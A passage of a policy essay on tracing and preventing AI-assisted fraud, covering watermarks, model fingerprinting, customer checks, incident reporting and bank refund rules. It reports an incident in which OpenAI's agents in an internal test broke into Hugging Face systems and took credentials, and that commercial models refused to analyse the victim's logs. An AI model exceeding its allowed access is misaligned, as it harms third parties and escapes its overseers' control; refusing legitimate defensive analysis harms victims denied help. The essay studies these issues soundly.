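- Heavy deletion and heavy rewriting together defeated both patterns, but left a log that would be of little use to the reseller's customers.

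The watermark did not noticeably reduce the agent's success rate, although it added 11 or 12 log entries to each long task. The watermark hides a pattern in the agent's choices, so it cannot use decisions with only one sensible option.

The watermark could help settle a dispute between a provider and a reseller, but it would do little for the woman who lost her savings. She has messages but not the agent's log, and the watermark identifies the developer's agent rather than the customer who used it. If the reseller switched to another model, its logs would have no mark, which would show that it had misrepresented its service but not which model it had used. An open-weight model that a scammer runs privately would also lack the mark unless he added it.

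Watermarks in ordinary text have similar limits. Chocron and colleagues point out that a watermark can at best show which model generated the text, not which account it came from, and that rewriting the text can remove many watermarks.

### Identifying a model from its answers

A fingerprint, unlike a watermark, does not require the developer to add anything. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models in four languages for one-word answers, such as a random number, color or animal. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When asked 30 times in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47.

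Bruckner compared how often each model gave each answer. When the test was set to wrongly reject genuine models at the same rate as it wrongly accepted different ones, both error rates were 7.3%. The study cost less than $35, so regular checks of a reseller would be cheap.

The method is much better at checking a claimed match than at identifying an unknown model. If an investigator compared an unknown model with all 165 models, about 12 would match incorrectly at that error rate. Matching a model to its nearest neighbor identified the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

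Fingerprints can also give misleading results for honest services. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to run the same model, and ten pairs differed about as much as two unrelated models. Some providers may have used compressed or updated versions. Heavy retraining can also hide a model's origins, as it did for one model that was built from Llama but looked more like Qwen. A fingerprint might therefore fail to show that a distilled copy came from Claude, particularly if its developer also trained it on other material.

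*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies the model inside an agent from its mistakes. The method is to ask the agent to pass awkward strings of characters to a software tool, then observe which errors occur and how the agent corrects them. With 50 such requests, it identified the right model 96.0% of the time, even when five of the six models were told to claim to be GPT-4o. With one request, accuracy was 65.2%.

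However, the six models all date from 2024. The investigator also needs a list of candidate models, and if the real model is not on it, the method will identify one that is. The investigator must also be able to see the tool's error messages, which a scam victim normally cannot.

Even a perfect fingerprint would be of limited use in tracing misuse of a privately run model. If investigators learn that a scammer used a particular version of Qwen, anyone who could have downloaded that version is still a suspect.

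### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face had expert staff and detailed records of the attack, which put it in a much better position than most victims. It still could not establish on its own who was responsible.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face reported that an attacker had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, and from there had reached several internal systems, a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials. The company's records contained more than 17,000 events, and it concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. But it did not know which model the agents used, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

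OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible either. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies found out:

- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face at first.
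- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that its agents had used. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face said that its own investigation had also turned up that storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack.

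Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes the conversation about the credentials as the moment OpenAI realized it was the same incident. The hostname was a strong clue, but Hugging Face had apparently not found it or not recognized its importance when it published its disclosure.

Only OpenAI could disclose that the agents came from an internal security test, that most of the activity involved an unreleased research model, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI did not specify in its first announcement what data its agents had accessed, how long they had access or which software they had exploited. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers and executives were putting significant pressure on the company to share more.

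The full technical report was less flattering, and it shows that good logs are of limited use if nobody recognizes what is in them. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the same kind of test on 27 June but decided they did not need to stop it.

Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing its own evidence. It first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. They refused because the logs contained real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish the victim of an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the stolen credentials nor the attacker's data left Hugging Face's systems.

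OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, argues in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* that the model provider had no way to check who was asking or where the logs came from. OpenMined thinks verified information about both could have justified a narrow exception. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions.

Using the method that Chocron and colleagues propose, Hugging Face could have put a marker in a file that the agents were likely to read, then asked the main providers to search for it. This might have helped, but the agents were running in OpenAI's research systems, so a search limited to customers' requests would have missed them.

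A criminal case would probably be harder to trace. Here the provider was also the user, so the companies did not have to trace the activity through a reseller or a stolen account to find the responsible party. OpenAI also chose to contact the victim.

### The cost to privacy and research

To trace a conversation, a provider has to keep it and a record of which account it came from. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, so these logs would be valuable to a blackmailer. Keeping them longer can help solve more old crimes, but it also means that a breach can expose more conversations.

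Chocron and colleagues try to limit how much a search intrudes on customers' privacy. The provider runs the search, so the investigator does not see unrelated conversations. Only authorized investigators can request a search, and the provider limits the number of requests and records them for later audits. Ordinary customers do not have to identify themselves in advance.

False matches would still expose innocent people's private conversations. In the example with 10,000 active conversations, the provider's staff might have to read parts of 150 of them to find one scammer. If the investigator asked five providers of that size, the number would rise to about 750. If providers automatically suspended every matching account, almost all of the suspended customers would be innocent.

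Supporters of tracing can reply that many providers already monitor conversations for misuse, and that searching a short period after a known crime affects fewer people than constant monitoring. This reply is good where the police need a court's approval and the provider checks each match carefully, but much weaker where the authorized investigator works for a government that is looking for its critics. The method that finds the scammer behind an agent would also find the owner of an agent that publishes anonymous political commentary. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such tools could track harmless users.

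Tracing people through their accounts also works better if providers know who their customers are, but this makes it harder for customers to stay anonymous. Some people have understandable reasons for avoiding official accounts. Many of the researchers who used unofficial resellers work in places such as China, where American companies do not offer their models. Zhang and colleagues do not treat this as misconduct in itself. If providers closed every reseller, these researchers would lose access along with the scammers.

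The loss to science might be smaller than it sounds, because the resellers are unreliable. On a test of medical questions, the official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly, while the versions from three resellers got about 37% right. A researcher who runs an open-weight model privately at least knows which model produced the results.

One reason not to restrict private models just to make crime easier to trace is that law-abiding users would lose them, while criminals who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. Hugging Face, for example, needed a private model to investigate an attack without sending its secrets to another company.

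The case for tracing is strongest for a narrow search after a specific crime. It is weaker for keeping everyone's conversations for years or making every user verify their identity. Those measures would burden all customers of hosted models, and a determined criminal could still avoid them by running a model privately.

### How to tell whether traceability is declining

The available figures show that investigators can fail to trace misuse in several ways, but not that these failures have become more common. Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested different services in different ways, so the difference between their results does not show a trend. The cases that Anthropic and OpenAI choose to publish do not show one either.

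The most direct measure of traceability would be a yearly sample of crimes in which police have good evidence that the criminal used AI. For each case, police would record whether they identified the provider, the account and the person, and how long each identification took. If they identified the account in 60 of 200 cases one year and 40 of 200 the next, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the fall, but a fall from 60 to 52 could easily be due to chance.

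Police would need to choose cases the same way each year. If they included only cases that providers reported, they would miss nearly everyone who used a private model. Computers that police seize from scammers would be a better source, because they may show which models the scammers used, whether or not a provider knew.

Providers could help explain a change by also publishing how often they searched their logs at the request of police and found nothing, and what share of the scam accounts they closed belonged to resellers. Researchers could help by repeating the same tests on the same resellers every few months. Wu and colleagues' second round suggests that they would need several rounds to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

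Police should also record where each attempt to trace misuse failed. Keeping logs somewhat longer might help if more attempts failed because providers had deleted them. If more failed because the misuse involved privately run models, longer retention would reduce customers' privacy somewhat and help the police very little, and investigators would have to rely more on bank and phone records.

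## Which measures would work and who should carry them

An AI provider may see a fraud ring's conversations with thousands of people weeks before any of them pays, whereas a bank normally sees one victim at a time, when the payment is being made. The main argument for leaving fraud prevention to banks and other companies that move money, rather than to AI developers, is that the crime ends with a payment, which those companies can block without knowing which chatbot the scammer used.

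Several governments require banks to prevent scams or refund victims, and some also place duties on telecoms companies and online platforms. The proposals for AI companies mostly concern cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so they would need changes to catch a scam ring.

### Customer checks that a scam ring would pass

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft asked Congress to let the US government halt the release of dangerous models. It also wants cloud providers to know which customers use AI models, according to Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026). Microsoft hopes for a law in the first half of 2027, but the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto one, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026).

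Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes know-your-customer checks that become stricter as the risk grows. Providers would identify anyone who obtains "frontier-scale compute or elevated access to high-risk capabilities" and find out who ultimately controls that access. They would then watch for signs of a stolen account, evasion or serious misuse. The checks would also cover intermediaries. KBY Technologies compares the checks to banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

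OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program already gives vetted experts who defend computer networks access to models that refuse fewer requests (OpenAI, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, 2026). To get more capable or more permissive models, customers have to meet stricter requirements, such as proving their identity, signing legal statements and accepting closer monitoring.

A scam ring could avoid both sets of checks, because an ordinary account can supply all the friendly messages it needs. Checks against fraud would therefore have to depend on what customers do with a model as well as how powerful it is. A provider could, for example, use four levels:

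- People who chat with a model themselves would need only a phone number or payment card.
- Businesses that use a model to write to large numbers of people would have to prove who they are, who controls them and what they tell the recipients.
- Resellers would have to identify themselves and show that they check their own customers.
- Customers whose accounts show signs of fraud would have to verify their identity again, with lower limits on use until someone had reviewed the account.

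The last level resembles steps OpenAI already lists for cyber misuse, including smaller quotas, renewed authentication and removal of access. The second level might have caught the Chinese dating studio that used Claude to run its profiles, but only if the resellers that supplied its accounts had been honest about their customers.

### Monitoring, warnings and reports to the police

Account monitoring can find scammers who pass the first check, but it also flags many innocent customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to scammers. If its software flags 80% of the scammers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag 80 scammers and 9,999 innocent customers.

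If each review takes ten minutes and reviewers cost $30 an hour, the provider spends about $630 for every scammer it finds. A ring can steal far more than that, but it may be able to replace the account for a few dollars, as the resellers in Anthropic's distillation cases did.

The provider gets more for its money if it also shares what it finds with companies that can act on it. The ring's conversations may contain the name on a fake dating profile, a phone number or the bank account where victims are told to send money. A dating app can then remove the profile, and a bank can block payments to the account.

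OpenAI wants AI companies to share warnings faster through the Frontier Model Forum or a similar body, because criminals use several models and accounts at once. It also suggests a government-led hub where AI companies and cloud providers exchange information about cyber threats in real time. A hub for fraud would also need banks, dating apps and messaging services. The companies could mostly share account numbers, phone numbers and profile details, without sharing the conversations themselves.

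OpenAI's plan includes sharing information with government agencies but not routine reports of scams to the police. A sensible rule would require a report when a reviewer finds an identifiable victim or an account that receives stolen money. Reporting every flagged conversation would overwhelm the police with false reports. People send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. Many of those messages presumably contain the scammer's own words, so crude software could report the victims as scammers.

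### Resellers and hosts

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (21 October 2026) proposes that governments require developers, inference providers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Inference providers host and run models, so they include companies that host open-weight models. But the blueprint concerns cybersecurity, and a host can protect its computers from hackers and still rent them to a scammer.

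To help combat fraud, resellers and hosts would also have to identify their larger customers. They would record who sent each request, when, and which model answered it, and keep these records for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. A reseller wouldn't need to keep the text of a conversation if the provider already had it, because the provider could find the suspicious request and the reseller could match its time to a customer.

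AI companies could put most of this into their contracts and cut off resellers that refuse. This would not work on anonymous resellers that hide behind networks of fake accounts, because the companies would have to find them first.

A host of an open-weight model generally has no such company above it, so the duty would have to come from a law or from the cloud company that rents it computers. Microsoft's checks on frontier-scale computing would miss many small hosts, since a model that writes convincing messages may need only one server. Record-keeping would also take a larger share of a small host's income than of a large one's. According to KBY Technologies, Microsoft says larger providers should share their tools with smaller ones, which would reduce this cost.

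### Before an open-weight release

The developer of an open-weight model has to act before release because it cannot recall the copies afterwards. Zhang therefore wants such developers to profile attackers first, and this reasoning applies equally to fraud.

OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for biological risks before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Other open-weight models scored about as well.

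A fraud assessment could follow the same pattern, comparing the new model without its safeguards to the best model anyone can already download. If the new model would help scammers much more, the developer could offer it only through its own service for several months and see how criminals use it before deciding whether to make it downloadable.

During this delay, researchers and small businesses would have to wait for a model they could run privately, and a rival might publish a similar one. The tests can also miss dangers. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

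Microsoft's proposal would not fill this gap. As Constantin explains, the company wants mandatory government testing only at the "true frontier" and would exempt open-weight models below that level to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. Those developers would decide for themselves whether to test for fraud.

### How incident reporting works

An incident-reporting regime tells companies which events to report, to whom and how quickly, and gives someone the power to act on the reports. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, borrowed from the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. His regime would work as follows:

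1. Before releasing a frontier model, the provider writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model poses no unacceptable risk.
2. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that case. If the provider had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, and then found it coaching someone to do so, it would have to report this even if the attack failed.
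3. The provider notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.
4. The agency coordinates an emergency response if one is necessary.
5. It investigates the cause, with access to the model and the company's documents, and can order every relevant provider to improve its safeguards.

Near misses count because they can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. In 2024, an American nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment building had not worked for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown. The follow-up matters as much as the report. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

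Ortega limits his regime to the most extreme threats, so a scam ring would normally fall outside it. Adding "fraud" to the list of threats would not be enough, because one more scam hardly weakens a claim about a model's overall effect on fraud. The next table lists suggestions for how each part would have to change, with illustrative figures in the last column.

| Part | For national security | For fraud |
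|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model poses no unacceptable risk | The model lets a ring deceive fewer than five times as many people as 2021 tools would |
| Trigger | Any event that weakens the claim | Linked accounts that target 100 people or take $1 million, or a sharp rise in the monthly total |
| Who reports | The provider | Providers, hosts and resellers, with a way for banks, police and victims to report too |
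| Recipient | A government agency responsible for national security threats | A consumer protection agency that can alert banks and police |
| Deadline | 24 hours | One hour for a payment that someone can still stop, monthly for totals |
| Follow-up | An investigation and orders to providers | The same, plus published yearly figures |

The trigger is the hardest part to get right. Companies have a reason to make few claims in their safety cases, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each safety case before release to make sure it includes the main risks. The agency would also have to stop companies from treating one fraud ring as many small incidents.

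Wider reporting is necessary because a provider often doesn't know that a scam has succeeded. Ortega acknowledges that consumers and other developers may need a way to report incidents. He doesn't settle how his regime would apply to open-weight models, but suggests that the host could notify the agency.

Microsoft would separate mandatory reports of critical incidents from joint work to contain those incidents and from protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. This division suits fraud because banks need warnings about payees long before investigators need full reports. A British bank transfer usually arrives within seconds, whereas Microsoft's reporting deadline, according to KBY Technologies, is 72 hours after a company confirms an incident.

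### What banks, telecoms companies and platforms already have to do

Britain has the best evidence on making companies pay for scams. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer persuades someone to send money. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally.

Australia will make companies responsible if they fail to take required steps against scams. Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which its financial and telecoms regulators introduced in December 2024, the bank pays if it failed in its duties, the telecoms company pays if only it failed, and the victim bears the loss if neither failed.

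| | Britain | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Banks and other payment firms | Banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms | Banks, some other payment firms and telecoms companies |
| Who pays | Sending and receiving firms, half each | Companies that break their duties | The bank or telecoms company that failed, otherwise the victim |
| Main limits | £85,000 per claim, and firms may deduct up to £100 | Most duties begin on 31 March 2027 | Phishing that leads to payments the victim did not authorise |
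| Romance scams | Covered for bank transfers within Britain | Covered if a company fails in its duties | Not covered if the victim sends the money herself |
| AI providers | Not included | Not among the first sectors | Not included |

The £85,000 limit comes from the final report of the consultancy Frontier Economics (2026), which evaluated the British rules on behalf of the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reported that the rules produced net benefits in their first year and that fraud fell by £73 million.

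Victims also recovered more of their money. Before the rules, firms refunded 60% of losses by value, and refunds depended heavily on the victim's bank (PSR, 2026, data for 2024). In the first quarter of 2026 they refunded 89%, and victims received £249.6 million over the year to March (PSR, 2026, dashboard).

Early evidence counts against critics' fears that guaranteed refunds would make people careless or encourage false claims. PSR's *The story so far* reported no sign of the feared spikes in claims, although it was too early to be sure. In the first year, firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reported that refunded victims in a survey of more than 1,500 adults said they felt more vigilant, though what people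 say about their own vigilance is weak evidence.

The results are less informative about romance scams. Frontier Economics measured only short-term effects and could not draw conclusions about long-running scams, because victims often report them late. A chatbot also saves scammers the most work in scams that build trust over weeks.

Australia's scam prevention rules have no results to measure yet. HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) reports that the government designated the first sectors in May 2026, in a legal instrument that took effect on 23 May. The Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025) describes a draft designation that listed social media, search engines and instant messaging. Under that draft, a company such as Meta would have duties as the operator of a messaging service but not as a publisher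 of AI models.

The Australian framework combines general principles for every company with a detailed code for each sector, according to an explanatory statement by the Australian Treasury (2026). Courts can impose penalties of up to A$50 million for each breach, and victims can sue for damages. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) explains that under draft rules, victims would also get refunds for verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation.

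One complaints body will handle disputes with banks, telecoms companies and platforms, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. This should spare victims from taking the same case to three places. The government could later designate AI providers as another sector under the framework, which would probably be easier than writing a separate law.

### One scam from first message to payment

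Suppose a fraud ring buys access to a hosted chatbot from a reseller and uses it to talk to 1,000 people in Britain. One of them is a woman who meets the chatbot on a dating app, where it poses as a man called Daniel. They move to a messaging service and write to each other every day for six weeks. Daniel then asks her to invest £20,000, and she sends the money to the account of a money mule, someone who lets criminals use his bank account. The mule passes it to a second mule, who buys cryptocurrency.

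| Stage | Who could stop it | What might give it away | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ring buys access | Reseller or AI provider | A buyer who hides his identity, or one payment card behind many accounts | Lawful customers also have to identify themselves |
| "Daniel" sends the first message | Dating app | Stolen photographs, or many profiles on one device | Some real users lose their profiles |
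| They write for six weeks | AI provider or messaging service | Many similar romances from linked accounts | Reviewers read some private conversations |
| She begins to have doubts | A friend, or a chatbot she asks for advice | A request for money from someone she has never met | Almost nothing |
| She sends £20,000 | Her bank | A large payment to a new payee | Delays to lawful payments |
| The money arrives | The first mule's bank | A quiet account that suddenly receives a large sum | An innocent customer's money may be frozen |
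| The money moves on | The second mule's bank or the cryptocurrency exchange | Money that leaves as soon as it arrives | The same, with only minutes to act |

If nobody stops the payment, her bank and the bank that receives it have to refund her. If her bank deducts the full £100, she gets back £19,900 and each bank pays £9,950. The second mule's bank, the dating app, the reseller and the AI provider pay nothing under the British rules.

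Banks have better evidence than AI providers when they act. Suppose that 500 of every 100,000 large first payments are scams, and that a bank's software is as accurate as the AI provider's in the earlier example. The software would flag 400 scams and 995 innocent payments, so more than a quarter of its alerts would be right, compared with fewer than one in 100 for the AI provider. The bank can also ask the customer about the payment, although scammers often coach their victims to lie.

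But the bank acts late, and each payment it blocks protects only one person. If the ring would have taken £20,000 from each of ten of its 1,000 targets, a bank that blocks one payment saves £20,000 and leaves £180,000 at risk. An AI provider that finds the ring's accounts in the third week could interrupt all 1,000 conversations.

Losing a chatbot account might interrupt the ring for only an hour. It can buy another account, paste in the old messages and continue, because it still has its most valuable asset, the trust it has built. But if the provider warns the dating app and the messaging service, those services can remove Daniel's profile and tell the woman why. The ring then loses weeks of work on every target the services can identify.

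### Are developers the wrong place to act?

The example partly supports the claim. Banks are the best place to stop a payment, and British banks have improved since they became liable for more of the losses. OpenAI made a related argument when it dropped persuasion from its framework and called for society-wide solutions. A developer that only publishes weights can do nothing about Daniel after it releases them.

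The claim is much weaker for a company that both trains and runs the model. That company may be the only one that can connect Daniel to the ring's other fake profiles on several dating apps. Leaving everything to banks would ignore the earliest evidence, and a warning in the third week would cost less than a refund in the seventh.

This doesn't mean AI providers should pay a fixed share of each refund. British banks can share the cost because a payment record shows which two firms handled the money, but no comparable record shows which model wrote a message. If providers had to pay only when investigators traced a scam to them, those with the best records would pay the most, and every provider would have a reason to keep fewer records.

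Australia's approach avoids much of this problem. A provider would be liable for failing to do specific things, such as checking resellers, reviewing linked accounts and passing on warnings, whether or not anyone could trace a particular scam to it. The new framework has not started yet, but Australia's financial regulator has already secured an A$35 million penalty from a bank for failures in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

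### Lawful users, displacement and surveillance

Identity checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. If it required everyone to show an identity document and 1% could not, more than 9 million people would lose access, many of them probably poor, displaced or afraid of their own government. Supporters of graded checks can answer that ordinary users would not need documents. That is true only as long as the lowest level of checks doesn't require them, and companies may be tempted to make that level stricter after each scandal.

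Stricter checks may also move scammers to places without them. Protection against payment fraud, for example, can be uneven. In the PSR data for 2024, payment firms outside the 14 largest British banking groups received fraud at a rate 41 times higher than those groups did. Scam rings could similarly move from large AI providers to careless hosts, and then to private copies of open-weight models.

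Proponents can reply that a ring that switches to running its own model needs equipment and someone who can maintain it, and that the model may be worse than the one it lost. This reply is weaker for phishing, where Czybik and colleagues got good results with open-weight models. If a ring does just as well with a private model, governments would get more from improving checks at banks and dating apps than from customer checks at AI providers.

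Surveillance is a more serious drawback, as it is for tracing. Software that looks for scams has to process millions of chatbot conversations, which can reveal more than payment records do. A woman's conversations may show why she was lonely, while a payment record shows only that she sent money to a man.

OpenAI says its monitoring should preserve privacy "where appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. Firmer limits would let staff read a conversation only after software has linked several suspicious accounts, require false alarms to be deleted quickly, and require a court order before the police can see a customer's messages. To block a payment, a bank needs only the number of the account about to receive the money, not any of those messages.
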